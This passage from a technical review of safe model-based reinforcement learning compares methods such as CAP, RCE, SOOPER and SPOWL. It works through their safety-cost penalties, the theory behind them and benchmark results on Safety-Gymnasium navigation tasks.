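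The filter describes the allowed actions with a single vector. Its direction determines which side of a boundary is allowed, and its length determines how much the filter forbids. For a cart that can push with a force between −1 and 1, a vector of 0.1 allows every force above −0.8, while a vector of 0.5 allows only pushes to the right. Training penalises long vectors slightly, so the filter learns not to forbid more than necessary. In an ablation, a version that learned the boundary's coefficients directly never became a reliable filter.

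Eisele and colleagues ran ten seeds on the Walker and on a cart-pole that had to reach a goal near the end of its track. On the cart-pole, Dyna-SAuR failed at most once per seed and earned the highest return of the safe methods. On the Walker, its return was about the same as Lagrangian PPO's. The hundredfold reduction in training failures held on both tasks against every other method tested. One of these, the model-based Infoprop-Dyna, has no safety measures and earned higher returns than Dyna-SAuR on both tasks.

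These counts exclude failures during the initial data collection. Dyna-SAuR needs 30,000 real steps on the cart-pole and 4 million on the Walker before its first filter works, and Eisele and colleagues collected these steps without safety constraints. They gave the other methods the same number of steps before counting failures, so the comparison is fair, but the total number of failures is unknown. The Walker's initial data equal 100 of the method's later 40,000-step rounds. MBPO learned the Ant in 300,000 steps, so Dyna-SAuR loses most of the data advantage that a learned model usually gives. The method is better suited to a designer who already has logs from an existing controller than to one who starts with an untested robot.

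Eisele and colleagues checked whether the model is accurate where the ensemble is certain, using the first five models of one cart-pole run. They compared predictions with the simulator on two grids of 81 × 81 states, with 32 actions per state. The one-step error was below 0.01 wherever the ensemble was certain, and the model was also accurate in a much larger region that the filter still avoided. This is good evidence for a system with four state variables, but they did not publish the same check for the Walker, which has 17.

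On the cart-pole, the region of certainty expanded from the centre of the track to a goal that the initial data did not cover, and the return rose with it. On the Walker, the return started high but then stagnated. Eisele and colleagues take this as a sign that the method does not yet expand the region efficiently when there are many state variables.

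## CAP: planning with PETS under an inflated safety cost

Conservative and adaptive penalty (CAP) is a safe version of PETS that adds a penalty for model uncertainty to the predicted safety cost of every step. Where the model is unreliable, a plan therefore needs a lower predicted cost to stay within the safety budget. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Bastani and colleagues, 2021) proves that a large enough penalty keeps the real system's average safety cost within the budget. The penalty in the proof is too large to use, so the working algorithm applies a smaller one and adjusts it after each episode.

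### The constrained cross-entropy method

PETS ranks candidate action sequences by predicted return alone. *Constrained Cross-Entropy Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wen and Topcu, 2018) puts safety first. If enough sampled candidates satisfy the safety limit, the method keeps the feasible ones with the highest return as its elite. Otherwise it ignores return and keeps the candidates with the lowest safety cost. It then refits the sampling distribution to the elite and samples again. Its candidates are whole policies tested without a learned model, while CAP's are action sequences tested in the model.

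Suppose the robot on the floor samples eight sequences, keeps three as the elite, and limits a plan's safety cost to 5. The figures below are invented and include only the first steering command of each sequence.

| Sequence | First steering command | Return | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 12 | 9 |
| B | 0.7 | 11 | 7 |
| C | 0.5 | 10 | 4 |
| D | 0.3 | 8 | 5 |
| E | 0.1 | 7 | 2 |
| F | −0.2 | 5 | 1 |
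| G | −0.5 | 3 | 0 |
| H | 0.8 | 9 | 8 |

PETS would keep A, B and C, and its next batch of steering commands would centre on 0.7. The constrained method discards A, B and H, keeps C, D and E, and centres the next batch on 0.3. If the limit were 1, only F and G would be feasible. That is fewer than three, so the method would keep the three sequences with the lowest safety cost, E, F and G, and centre the next batch on −0.2.

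This fallback lets the search start from an infeasible point. Wen and Topcu give conditions under which the search converges, and in their experiments it found feasible policies from infeasible starts.

Putting safety first can also stop the agent from moving at all. *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues, 2026) describes a navigation task in which the robot can reach the goal only by leaving its lane or crossing a forbidden region. The constrained cross-entropy method respected both limits in all 40 episodes and never reached the goal. If both limits are absolute, standing still is the right answer. The paper's planner, TierCEM, lets the designer rank the constraints and treat progress as one of them. It reached the goal every time by breaking the lower-ranked limit.

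### RCE: judging a plan by its worst prediction

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method*, combined this search with an ensemble like the one in PETS. Their robust cross-entropy method (RCE) runs each plan through all four or five networks. It averages the predicted rewards, but for the safety cost it takes the highest prediction at each step:

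Σ 0.4^t × max over networks b of c(s_{t+1} as predicted by b)

The safety cost here is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and the limit is zero. A plan is feasible only if no network predicts a violation in the next eight steps. Sauté PETS, by contrast, averages over its particles and can accept a plan in which a few particles exceed the budget. The steep discount of 0.4 doesn't affect which plans pass, but when every plan fails, it makes the planner choose plans that postpone the violation.

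RCE uses the fallback only when it has no feasible plan. With the limit of 1 in the example, it would refit to F and G alone. Liu and colleagues argue that this is why RCE does better than subtracting a large penalty from the reward. When few plans are safe, a penalised search fills the rest of the elite with unsafe ones, which shift the next batch towards unsafe plans. CAP's search has the same weakness, since it would keep E.

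The table gives the mean number of violations in the first 10,000 training steps over three seeds. All three planners used the same learned models, so the differences come from how they chose plans.

| Task | RCE | Cross-entropy search with a penalty | Random search with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal 1 | 16 | 184 | 169 |
| Point Goal 2 | 231 | 746 | 601 |
| Car Goal 1 | 7 | 104 | 139 |
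| Car Goal 2 | 96 | 578 | 509 |

RCE had 69% to 93% fewer violations than the penalised cross-entropy search, with a slightly lower return. On Point Goal 1 it converged after 10,000 real steps, half of them random, while Lagrangian TRPO needed 4 million. Liu and colleagues call this a factor of 40, but the ratio is 400. They also replaced the robot's simulated lidar with the relative positions of nearby objects, which made the dynamics easier to learn.

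### From model error to an inflated safety cost

Taking the worst of five predictions is a rule of thumb, and nothing shows that five networks are pessimistic enough. Ma and colleagues instead derive how much pessimism is sufficient. Let e(s, a) be the model's error for action a in state s, measured on the same scale from 0 to 1 as ε_m in MBPO's bound. Let B be an upper limit on the expected safety cost that can follow any state. If each step costs at most 1, B can be set to 1/(1 − γ). Then for any policy,

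true safety cost ≤ predicted safety cost + γ B E_model[ Σ γ^t e(s_t, a_t) ]

The proof compares imaginary runs that start in the model and switch to reality partway through. A run that switches after t steps and one that switches after t + 1 differ in a single transition. Both then continue in reality, where the remaining cost lies between 0 and B, so an error of e in that transition changes the expected cost by at most γ^(t+1) B e. A run that switches immediately has the true cost and one that never switches has the predicted cost, so adding up these changes over all t gives the bound on the difference between the two costs.

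The average on the right is over states that the policy visits in the model, so an algorithm can charge for the error at each imagined step. It doesn't know e, but suppose it has an upper bound u(s, a) on it. The inflated constraint is then

E_model[ Σ γ^t ( c(s_t, a_t) + γ B u(s_t, a_t) ) ] ≤ d

where d is the safety budget. Every policy that satisfies this constraint in the model also satisfies the original average constraint in reality. The reward is unchanged, so the agent can still take an uncertain route if its budget covers the extra charge.

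Even small errors can use up much of the safety budget. With γ = 0.99 and B = 100, an error of 0.001 at every step adds 9.9 to the discounted safety cost, or about 40% of a budget of 25. An error of 0.0025 uses almost all of it.

### The theorem for small problems

If the environment has a finite set S of states and a finite set A of actions, the agent can calculate u by counting. Let n(s, a) be the number of times it has tried action a in state s. Ma and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy that satisfies the inflated constraint is safe in reality if

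u(s, a) = √( |S| / (8 n(s, a)) × ln( 4 |S| |A| / δ ) )

Halving this bound takes four times as much data.

A corollary extends the result to training. If the agent computes a new policy in each of K rounds, it can allow a failure probability of δ/K per round, which keeps the total at most δ. The penalty grows slowly with K because K appears inside the logarithm. With 64 states, 4 actions and δ = 0.05, training for 30 rounds raises the penalty by only 16%, and with probability at least 95%, none of the 30 policies violates the constraint.

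The corollary's guarantee covers only policies that solve the inflated problem, so it does not apply to the random policy that CAP uses to collect its first data. The agent cannot skip this initial data collection, because the penalty for an action it has never tried is infinite.

### Why the proved penalty is too large

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the inflated problem may have no solution with the penalty used in their proof. Their gridworld experiment has 64 states, 4 actions and 30 rounds, so u = 10.3/√n at δ = 0.05, where n is the number of times the agent has tried an action in a given state. The error can never exceed 1, so this bound is uninformative until n reaches 107. The experiment collects 15,000 transitions, an average of 59 for each combination of state and action, which is just over half the number needed.

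The gridworld's safety limit is 0.1, apparently as an average per step. For the penalty alone to fit within this limit, γBu would have to fall to 0.1. That takes about 100 million visits to each combination that the policy uses, even if the policy never incurs real safety cost.

The same difficulty affects robots trained in a simulator. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar bound for that case and inflates the safety cost by the disagreement between simulators with different physical settings. The paper points out that any such penalty shrinks the set of feasible policies. Its theorem assumes that at least one feasible policy remains. If none does, the designer needs a better simulator or data from the real robot.

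### A heuristic penalty with feedback

CAP replaces the penalty from the proof with κu(s, a), where κ is an adjustable scale. In small problems, this penalty is κ/√n. For continuous states, CAP uses an ensemble of networks, as PETS does, and sets u to the largest standard deviation any network predicts for the next state.

CAP inflates the safety cost according to the spread that its networks predict. In PETS, this spread mainly captures randomness in the environment, not the disagreement between networks that signals a lack of data. CAP borrowed the measure from earlier work on learning from recorded data. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) notes that researchers have interpreted that penalty as environmental noise, lack of data or both. In a deterministic simulator, a large predicted spread mostly reflects a poor fit, so the measure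 is reasonable. On a noisy real robot, it would keep inflating the cost even where the agent already has plenty of data.

After each episode, CAP compares the real safety cost C with the budget and updates the scale:

κ ← max(0, κ + α (C − d))

Here α is a small step size. The Lagrangian method updates its multiplier λ by the same rule, but λ scales the safety cost itself, while κ scales the uncertainty penalty. Ma and colleagues call the rule a PI controller, although the formula has only the integral term.

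Setting κ by feedback makes the penalty usable but gives up the guarantee. A penalty proved to be large enough would keep the true cost below the budget by a margin. The controller lowers κ whenever there is a margin, which moves the cost towards the limit, and it can detect that κ is too low only when an episode exceeds the budget.

The controller also assumes that a higher κ makes the agent safer, which isn't always true. *Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026) tested a planner for a robot that sees fixed and moving obstacles through lidar. The robot collided in 26% of episodes with no uncertainty penalty, 30% with a penalty on ensemble disagreement weighted at 1, and 34% with a weight of 5. With 200 episodes per setting, part of the rise could be chance, but there was no sign that the penalty reduced collisions.

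Wang attributes this to disagreement being almost unrelated to danger, with a correlation below 0.15. The penalty steered the robot towards predictable places, some of them close to obstacles. Penalising plans whose predicted lidar readings showed a nearby obstacle cut collisions to 1%. In such an environment, CAP's controller would respond to collisions by raising κ, which could cause more of them. Wang limits the finding to tasks with hidden information and abrupt costs, and reports that uncertainty penalties work better when the agent observes the full state and the dynamics are smooth.

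### The gridworld experiment

Ma and colleagues first tested CAP on 100 random 8 × 8 gridworlds, in which 20% of moves slipped in a random direction. Each state had its own random probabilities of a reward and a safety cost. In each of 30 rounds, the agent collected 500 transitions, updated its model and solved the inflated problem exactly by linear programming.

| Scale κ | Return | Safety cost (limit 0.1) | Policies over the limit, of 30 |
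|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.494 | 0.098 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.454 | 0.089 | 0.7 |
| 0.05 | 0.468 | 0.091 | 2.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.468 | 0.094 | 6.0 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.097 | 10.2 |

The adaptive version had no violations in the 100 gridworlds, and its return was within about 1% of the return obtained with no penalty. The fixed scales from 0.01 to 0.1 had lower returns and more violations. With no penalty, about a third of the policies went over the limit. The right scale differed between gridworlds, so a fixed value was too lax in some and too strict in others.

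The experiment did not use the penalty from the proof, though Ma and colleagues present these results as support for the theorem and its corollary. The coefficient in the proof is 10.3, about 100 times the largest fixed κ they tested, and the adaptive version starts by halving κ from a high value until the problem has a solution. The controller also seems to have received each policy's exact expected cost, which a real agent can only estimate from episodes.

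According to the paper's appendix, CAP's average return in the first round was higher than the best safe policy's, possibly because the first policy violated the constraint. This is hard to reconcile with the count of zero violations, unless the count leaves out the first round.

### Half-cheetah: the same return with a tenth of the data

The second test used a half-cheetah with a speed limit. The reward is the forward speed minus a small penalty for effort, and the safety cost is the absolute speed, so the agent can't increase its reward without increasing its safety cost. Ma and colleagues compared CAP with Lagrangian PPO and with FOCOPS, a model-free method that corrects each policy update to respect the constraint.

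| Method | Real steps | Return | Safety cost (limit 152) | Training episodes over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAP | 100,000 | 1,456 | 144 | 1.7 of 100 |
| Lagrangian PPO | 1 million | 1,437 | 151 | 108 of 1,000 |
| FOCOPS | 1 million | 1,591 | 160 | 203 of 1,000 |
| Lagrangian PPO | 100,000 | 670 | 98 | 0 of 100 |
| FOCOPS | 100,000 | 456 | 85 | 0 of 100 |
| PETS, no limit | 100,000 | 2,331 | 344 | 79 of 100 |

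CAP matched the return of Lagrangian PPO with a tenth of the real steps. FOCOPS had a 9% higher return than CAP, but its final safety cost was above the limit. These results suggest that a model-based agent does not always have to give up return to be safe.

CAP was also safer per episode, exceeding the limit in 1.7% of training episodes, compared with 11% for Lagrangian PPO and 20% for FOCOPS. CMBPO and Jayant and Bhatnagar's method instead had fewer violations because their training was shorter. The model-free agents had no violations in their first 100,000 steps only because they had not yet learned to run.

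CAP's return was 38% below that of unconstrained PETS, but the speed limit accounts for most of the gap. The safety cost has a discount factor of 0.99, so running at a constant speed v costs about 100v and earns at most 1,000v over a 1,000-step episode. A limit of 152 therefore allows a constant speed of 1.52 and a return of about 1,520, and CAP reached 96% of that. (An agent that runs faster late in the episode could earn more, because discounting hides most of the late cost.)

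The task suits the method because speed gives a safety signal at every step and a runner that is too fast can slow down again. A 30-step plan is therefore long enough to control the safety cost.

The pseudocode compares the cost of each 30-step plan with the full limit. If the code did the same, the limit would allow a speed of 5.8, well above the roughly 3.4 that unconstrained PETS reached, and so would have no effect. But the limit slowed the agent even at κ = 0, so the code presumably scales it to the length of the plan.

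The ablation shows how much depends on κ.

| Scale κ | Return | Safety cost (limit 152) | Episodes over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,588 | 198 | 80 |
| 0.1 | 1,774 | 180 | 70 |
| 1 | 1,093 | 112 | 0 |
| 10 | −37 | 5 | 0 |
| Adaptive | 1,456 | 144 | 1.7 |

At κ = 0 the planner is an ordinary constrained cross-entropy search, and it exceeded the safety limit in most episodes. At κ = 10 the agent hardly moved. On this task, the safety cost fell steadily as κ rose, as the controller mainly assumes. The adaptive version started at κ = 1, which was already safe as a fixed value, and earned a third more reward than that fixed setting by moving closer to the limit. Had it started at 0.1, it would probably have violated the limit more often before κ rose far enough.

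### Car-Racing: a limit of zero

In Car-Racing, the agent sees an overhead image of the track and incurs a safety cost of 1 whenever a wheel skids. The limit is zero, so a single skid exceeds it. CAP used a model designed for images and, for this task, set u to the disagreement within an ensemble.

After 200,000 steps, CAP had a return of 21.7 and a mean safety cost of 0.4. FOCOPS had a return of 23.4 and a mean safety cost of 0.8 after a million steps. Lagrangian PPO learned to stand still, with no skids and a return of −3.2. CAP exceeded the limit in 93 of its 200 training episodes, and FOCOPS in 581 of 1,000. Early violations were unavoidable because the initial random policy skids.

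With a limit of zero, the controller can raise κ but never lower it, because an episode's cost can't be negative. If early skids raise κ too far, it stays too high. The choice of κ was also less clear-cut than on the half-cheetah. Fixing κ at 1 led to 30 violations, a third as many as with the adaptive version, but the return was 6.2.

### SOOPER: an inflated cost with a safe fallback

A more recent method, SOOPER, uses an inflated safety cost without the risk that no policy is feasible. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, assume that the agent starts with a cautious policy already known to be safe. Before each action, SOOPER uses the inflated cost to make a pessimistic estimate of the safety cost of taking that action and then following the cautious policy for the rest of the episode. If this estimate plus the safety cost so far would reach the budget,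 the agent follows the cautious policy instead.

Suppose the budget is 25, the agent has used 10, and there is no discounting. If the estimate for the proposed action is 12, the total is 22 and the agent may proceed. If the estimate is 16, the total is 26 and the cautious policy takes over. An excessive penalty only makes the agent switch to the cautious policy sooner, so it always has an action available.

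Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SOOPER satisfies an average constraint in every training episode. The proof covers continuous states but requires a calibrated model, smooth dynamics with known bounds, and a cautious policy that is safe. Its penalty contains the factor γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 for γ = 0.99, so the penalty is large for the same reason as CAP's.

In practice, SOOPER trains its policy much as MBPO does and measures uncertainty by the spread of the ensemble's predictions. In an ablation on a cart-pole, larger penalties kept the agent within its limit more consistently but lowered returns. SOOPER stayed within the limit throughout learning on five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those used to train the cautious policy. It also stayed within the limit on a real remote-controlled race car that had to drive around three tyres, and earned about twice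 the cautious policy's return over five runs.

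## Constrained planners and model-free agents on common benchmark tasks

Researchers have tested CAP, SMBPO and Sauté RL mostly on tasks they chose themselves, so the published returns are hard to compare. Two navigation tasks, PointGoal1 and CarGoal1, are the closest to a shared test. Both belong to a successor to Safety Gym presented in *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). A robot has 1,000 steps to reach as many goals as it can, and the goal moves each time the robot reaches it. The reward is the progress towards the goal plus 1 for each goal reached. Every step inside one of eight hazard zones adds 1 to the safety cost. The harder PointGoal2 has ten hazards and ten fragile vases, and touching a vase also adds to the safety cost.

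### OmniSafe's planners at a limit of 1

OmniSafe's *Model-based Algorithms* reports results for PETS and several safe planners after 1 million real steps, with a cost limit of 1. The constrained planner combines Wen and Topcu's search with the PETS model, and the robust planner is RCE. LOOP adds a critic to the planner, so a short plan's score includes an estimate of the return after its last step. SafeLOOP is LOOP with a safety limit. Each percentage is a safe planner's return as a share of the return from LOOP, for SafeLOOP, or from PETS, for the others.

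| Planner | CarGoal1: return | CarGoal1: safety cost | PointGoal1: return | PointGoal1: safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PETS, no limit | 33.07 | 61.20 | 27.66 | 49.16 |
| Robust planner | 29.08 (88%) | 1.02 | 25.39 (92%) | 2.46 |
| Constrained planner | 27.60 (83%) | 1.03 | 24.98 (90%) | 1.87 |
| CAP | 23.33 (71%) | 0.48 | 9.45 (34%) | 0.64 |
| LOOP, no limit | 25.41 | 62.64 | 25.08 | 55.23 |
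| SafeLOOP | 22.09 (87%) | 0.16 | 22.94 (91%) | 0.04 |

The robust and constrained planners reduced PETS's safety cost by at least 95% and its return by 8% to 17%, but their mean safety costs were above the limit of 1 on both tasks. On CarGoal1 they exceeded it by only 2% to 3%, much less than the variation between runs. On PointGoal1 the constrained planner's cost was almost twice the limit and the robust planner's was almost two and a half times the limit. The robust planner scores each plan with its most pessimistic network, yet its safety cost was no lower than the constrained planner's.

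SafeLOOP had the lowest safety cost on both tasks. Its return on CarGoal1 was only 67% of PETS's, but most of that gap does not come from the safety limit. LOOP without the limit earned 77% of PETS's return, and SafeLOOP earned 87% of LOOP's.

CAP stayed within the limit on both tasks but lost two-thirds of the return on PointGoal1. Its return there varied widely, with a mean of 9.45 and a spread of 8.62. The controller that adjusts its uncertainty penalty may be responsible, if OmniSafe applies it to the safety cost of whole episodes. With a limit of 1, an early episode with a safety cost of 49, the average for PETS, raises the penalty scale by 48 times the step size. An episode with no safety cost lowers it by only one step size, so reversing that increase takes 48 such episodes.

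### Model-free agents at a limit of 25

OmniSafe tested its model-free agents with a limit of 25. Its *On-Policy Algorithms* reports results for TRPO, PPO and their safe versions after 10 million steps, and its *Off-Policy Algorithms* reports results for soft actor-critic (SAC) and similar methods after 3 million.

| Agent | CarGoal1: return | CarGoal1: safety cost | PointGoal1: return | PointGoal1: safety cost |
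|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, no limit | 36.60 | 55.58 | 27.20 | 45.88 |
| Lagrangian TRPO | 27.04 | 26.80 | 18.51 | 22.98 |
| Sauté TRPO | 16.67 | 23.58 | 16.18 | 29.94 |
| Simmer TRPO | 15.08 | 23.22 | 11.64 | 30.00 |
| PPO, no limit | 33.41 | 58.06 | 25.44 | 55.72 |
| Lagrangian PPO | 13.27 | 21.72 | 12.96 | 25.80 |
| Sauté PPO | 7.12 | 21.68 | 7.06 | 20.04 |
| Simmer PPO | 8.45 | 18.98 | 8.30 | 25.32 |
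| SAC, no limit | 35.71 | 54.73 | 27.04 | 67.57 |
| Lagrangian SAC | 10.83 | 22.67 | 21.45 | 19.17 |

Sauté TRPO kept 46% of TRPO's return on CarGoal1 and 59% on PointGoal1, while Sauté PPO kept 21% and 28% of PPO's. Simmer did no better overall. Despite the lower returns, Sauté did not achieve the almost-sure safety it is designed for. Sauté PPO's mean safety cost on CarGoal1 was 21.68, with a standard deviation of 29.11. Some results must have been well over the budget of 25, because if all of them had been between 0 and 25, the standard deviation could not have exceeded √(21.68 × (25 − 21.68)), or about 8.5.

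Sootla and colleagues got very different results in their own test on Point Goal, where Sauté TRPO nearly matched TRPO's return and used almost none of its safety budget. One possible reason is that they fixed the hazard's position to rule out unsolvable episodes. Sauté also did much better on OmniSafe's running tasks, in which the safety cost depends on the robot's speed. Sauté PPO's return was within 9% of Lagrangian PPO's on the ant, half-cheetah and humanoid, and its mean safety costs there were below 18, with little variation.

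Tomilin and colleagues saw a different failure in *CRAX*. PPO with Sauté met the limit of 25 in two of eight environments. In the other six it behaved much like ordinary PPO, exceeding the limit rather than losing return. The rankings also differ between the two benchmarks. P3O, a version of PPO that adds a penalty for exceeding the limit, was one of the two strongest methods in *CRAX*, but in OmniSafe's tests on CarGoal1 it had a return of −1.10 and a safety cost of 50.58.

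### Why the planner and model-free results can't be subtracted

The robust planner's return on CarGoal1 is 22 points higher than Sauté PPO's. OmniSafe tested the planners and the model-free agents under different conditions, so this difference doesn't measure the benefit of planning.

| Condition | Planners | PPO and TRPO versions | SAC versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost limit | 1 | 25 | 25 |
| Real steps | 1 million | 10 million | 3 million |
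| Hazards and goal | Exact relative positions | Lidar | Lidar |

The cost limit of 1 puts the planners at a disadvantage, because a stricter limit can remove much of an agent's return even when the agent still fails to comply. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* includes results for Lagrangian PPO at limits of 25 and 2, after 5 million steps. Lowering the limit reduced its return from 14.5 to 8.5 on PointGoal1 and from 18.4 to 3.5 on CarGoal1. Its safety cost also fell, but only to 13.5 and 7.5, still far above the limit of 2.

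OmniSafe's page also doesn't specify whether the planners' limit of 1 applies to an episode or to a single plan. With three-step plans and a limit of 1 per plan, a 200-step episode could accumulate a safety cost of about 70. If the limit applies to plans, a mean of 1.02 per episode doesn't show whether a planner met it.

The planners trained on a tenth as many real steps as the PPO and TRPO agents. This also puts the planners at a disadvantage, although PETS was designed to learn quickly and may have gained little from more steps.

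The planners had better information than the model-free agents. In the source code that OmniSafe (2023) published for the planners' version of the tasks, the default observation contains the exact position of the goal and every hazard relative to the robot. The standard lidar divides the robot's surroundings into 16 sectors and shows only the nearest object of each kind in a sector, so one hazard can hide another. Relative positions also make the dynamics easier to learn. The code includes a function that calculates the safety cost from the positions by checking whether the robot is within 0.2 metres of the centre of a hazard, so a planner that uses this function doesn't need to learn what is dangerous.

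Differences in code also make results harder to compare. At a limit of 25 on CarGoal1, Lagrangian PPO scored 13.27 in OmniSafe after 10 million steps and 18.4 in the world-model paper after 5 million. *PIGDreamer* reports a return of 22.2 for Lagrangian TRPO, compared with 27.04 in OmniSafe. A five-point gap between results from different papers may therefore not reflect any difference between the methods.

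*PIGDreamer* (2025) shows how comparing agents under different safety-cost limits can mislead. Its agent, which plans with a learned model, had a limit of 2, while the four model-free agents it was compared with had a limit of 25. The paper describes its agent as better in both reward and safety. On CarGoal1, however, the agent's return of 14.5 was lower than that of three of the four model-free agents, and its safety cost of 4.2 was more than twice its limit. Among recent model-free papers, *SB-TRPO* (2025) sets the limit to zero, and *SGPC* (2026) compares agents at 25, 15 and 5. Results at several limits are more useful than results at one because they show how quickly return falls as the limit tightens.

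### What the learned model costs

A safe model-based agent can get less reward than an unconstrained model-free agent because its learned model makes it worse at the task or because the safety limit rules out high-reward behaviour. Testing an unconstrained model-based agent helps to separate these effects. The difference between its reward and the model-free agent's is due to the learned model, and the difference between its reward and the safe agent's is due to the constraint.

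On CarGoal1, TRPO earned 36.6, PETS 33.1 and the robust planner 29.1. Naive subtraction would attribute 3.5 points of the loss to the model and 4.0 to the constraint. On PointGoal1, PETS earned slightly more than TRPO, but PETS had exact positions and TRPO had lidar, which could hide a real loss from using the model.

TD-MPC2 is a better match because it also uses lidar. It is unconstrained, plans in a compact internal state that it learns, and uses a critic to estimate the value at the end of each plan. The returns below come from the world-model paper for TD-MPC2, after 5 million steps, and from OmniSafe for TRPO, after 10 million.

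| Task | TD-MPC2 | TRPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 27.5 | 27.2 | +1% |
| CarGoal1 | 34.8 | 36.6 | −5% |
| PointGoal2 | 27.4 | 25.6 | +7% |
| PointButton1 | 33.4 | 30.6 | +9% |

These differences are small enough that implementation alone could explain them. So on tasks with simple robots, an agent with a good learned model seems to lose little or no return, and it needs less real data.

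When Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tested MBPO on fifteen tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, it learned nothing on six of them, while SAC made progress on all six. MBPO without its model-generated data is SAC, so the comparison isolates the effect of that data. On two of the six tasks, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil also varied the share of model-generated data in each training batch, and returns fell as the share rose. In the task where a humanoid has to stand up, even a small share seriously harmed performance.

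Replacing the learned model with the simulator itself made every imagined step correct. MBPO then improved on tasks where it had failed completely, but on four of the six tasks tested it still didn't learn faster than SAC. Prediction errors therefore can't account for the whole loss. MBPO updates its networks 20 times per real step, compared with once for SAC, and heavy training on old data can make networks slower to learn anything new. Periodically resetting the policy and critic helped MBPO on some tasks, but SAC gained from the same resets and stayed ahead on most of those tasks.

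A year after the 2024 paper concluded that the gap was fundamental, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil used their two repairs to the model's training to close it on all the humanoid and four-legged tasks where MBPO had failed. Both repairs were needed. The two exceptions were hopper tasks, in which the robot's observation includes a contact sensor whose reading jumps when the foot touches the ground. The networks predict a smooth Gaussian distribution, which represents such jumps poorly, and removing the sensor brought the repaired method level with SAC on one of the two tasks. A safe version of MBPO could have the same problem learning a safety cost that jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of a hazard.

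If a safety limit were added to the original MBPO on one of the tasks it fails, the resulting agent would earn almost no return. Comparing that agent only with SAC would make the limit appear to cause a very large loss of performance, even though the original MBPO already earns almost no return on that task without the limit.

### What the constraint costs

The 2025 world-model paper gives the most direct evidence on the constraint. Its safe agent, SPOWL, uses the TD-MPC2 model. All the paper's agents used lidar and trained for 5 million steps. The last column gives the highest return among the three model-free methods, Lagrangian PPO, CPO and CVPO, with a limit of 25. Of these, CVPO reuses old data. Safety costs are in brackets.

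| Task | TD-MPC2, no limit | SPOWL | Return kept | Best model-free return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 27.5 (52.3) | 26.9 (1.5) | 98% | 19.2 (31.0) |
| CarGoal1 | 34.8 (51.2) | 31.3 (1.0) | 90% | 21.6 (25.6) |
| PointPush1 | 20.8 (34.2) | 18.7 (1.8) | 90% | 10.4 (25.8) |
| DoggoGoal1 | 27.9 (72.6) | 19.0 (0.3) | 68% | 0 |
| AntGoal1 | 61.0 (70.9) | 38.9 (2.0) | 64% | 5.1 (23.6) |
| PointGoal2 | 27.4 (179.0) | 13.7 (4.8) | 50% | 3.2 (26.1) |
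| PointButton1 | 33.4 (103.3) | 10.0 (5.4) | 30% | 10.1 (53.6) |

SPOWL's loss ranges from 2% to 70%, so no single figure describes how much return an agent loses by being safe. The two Point Goal tasks show where the loss comes from. TD-MPC2 earned the same return on both, so the extra obstacles in PointGoal2 don't slow down an agent that ignores them. SPOWL had to go around them and lost half its return. The percentages are upper limits on the loss that the constraint makes unavoidable, since a better safe agent might lose less.

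SPOWL beat the model-free agents on return in six of the seven tasks, with much lower safety costs in most of them. On PointButton1, CVPO matched SPOWL's return but incurred ten times the safety cost. According to the paper, model-free methods learned AntGoal1 and DoggoGoal1, but their returns in its table are at most 5.1 on AntGoal1 and 0 on DoggoGoal1. SafeDreamer could not start collecting data on AntGoal1 because it needs episodes longer than 16 steps and the task can end sooner.

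SPOWL avoids the fixed threshold of constrained cross-entropy search, which proved hard to set. In the paper's tests, a low threshold stopped the agent from exploring, so it hardly learned, and higher ones led to rapidly rising safety costs. SPOWL instead trains a cautious policy alongside the model and uses it as a moving standard:

1. It runs the policy in the model several times and averages the predicted return and safety cost.
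2. It searches for three-step plans that do at least as well on both measures.
3. It executes the first action of the resulting plan only if the critics rate that action at least as high as the policy's on return and no higher on safety cost. Otherwise, it follows the policy.

The plan supplied more than 60% of the actions. How much the learned model helped depended on the robot. Planning alone worked well on PointGoal1, where the robot's movements are easy to predict. On DoggoGoal1, which uses a four-legged robot, the policy alone learned faster, and planning matched it only near the end of training.

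On PointGoal1, SPOWL's safety cost averaged 13.3 per 1,000 steps over the whole of training, about nine times its final figure of 1.5. CPO averaged 27.5 and Lagrangian PPO 36.1, so the model-based agent was safer during training as well. The paper acknowledges, however, that violations can occur before a good policy emerges.

### Planning from recorded data

An agent can avoid committing safety violations during training by learning only from recorded data. Younger (2026) tested this approach on PointGoal1 and PointGoal2 in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*. The data must still include violations so that the model can learn to recognize them.

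Younger's planner also applies the safety limit differently during the search. In cross-entropy planning, the limit only filters sequences already sampled, and fewer of them pass with more hazards or longer plans. Younger starts from a small sampled plan and improves it with the model's gradients, repeatedly solving a simplified version of the problem around the current plan. A learned network estimates the distance to the nearest violation. The safety margin may shrink by at most 5% per step, so a robot with a 40 cm margin may lose at most 2 cm in the next step.

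In the main comparison, this planner had fewer violations than sampling planners that drew 128 times as many samples in the same computing time, but the difference was not statistically significant. Its return was significantly higher for plans of 20 and 30 steps. It was much less safe without the sampled starting plan.

These returns can't be compared with SPOWL's or OmniSafe's, because Younger ends every episode at its first violation. A planner that enters a hazard early loses any reward it could have earned later, so a low return can result from early violations as well as from caution.

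## ActSafe and SBSRL: guarantees during learning and their price in data

CAP's guarantee covers only small problems with a finite number of states. ActSafe and SBSRL (sampling-based safe reinforcement learning) have proofs for continuous states and actions. These proofs show that, with high probability, every policy the agent runs during training satisfies an average constraint with budget d.

### Optimism about reward, pessimism about safety

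An agent that is still learning can predict only a range of outcomes for each policy. Suppose the robot on the floor has a safety budget of 25 and its data are consistent with these invented ranges.

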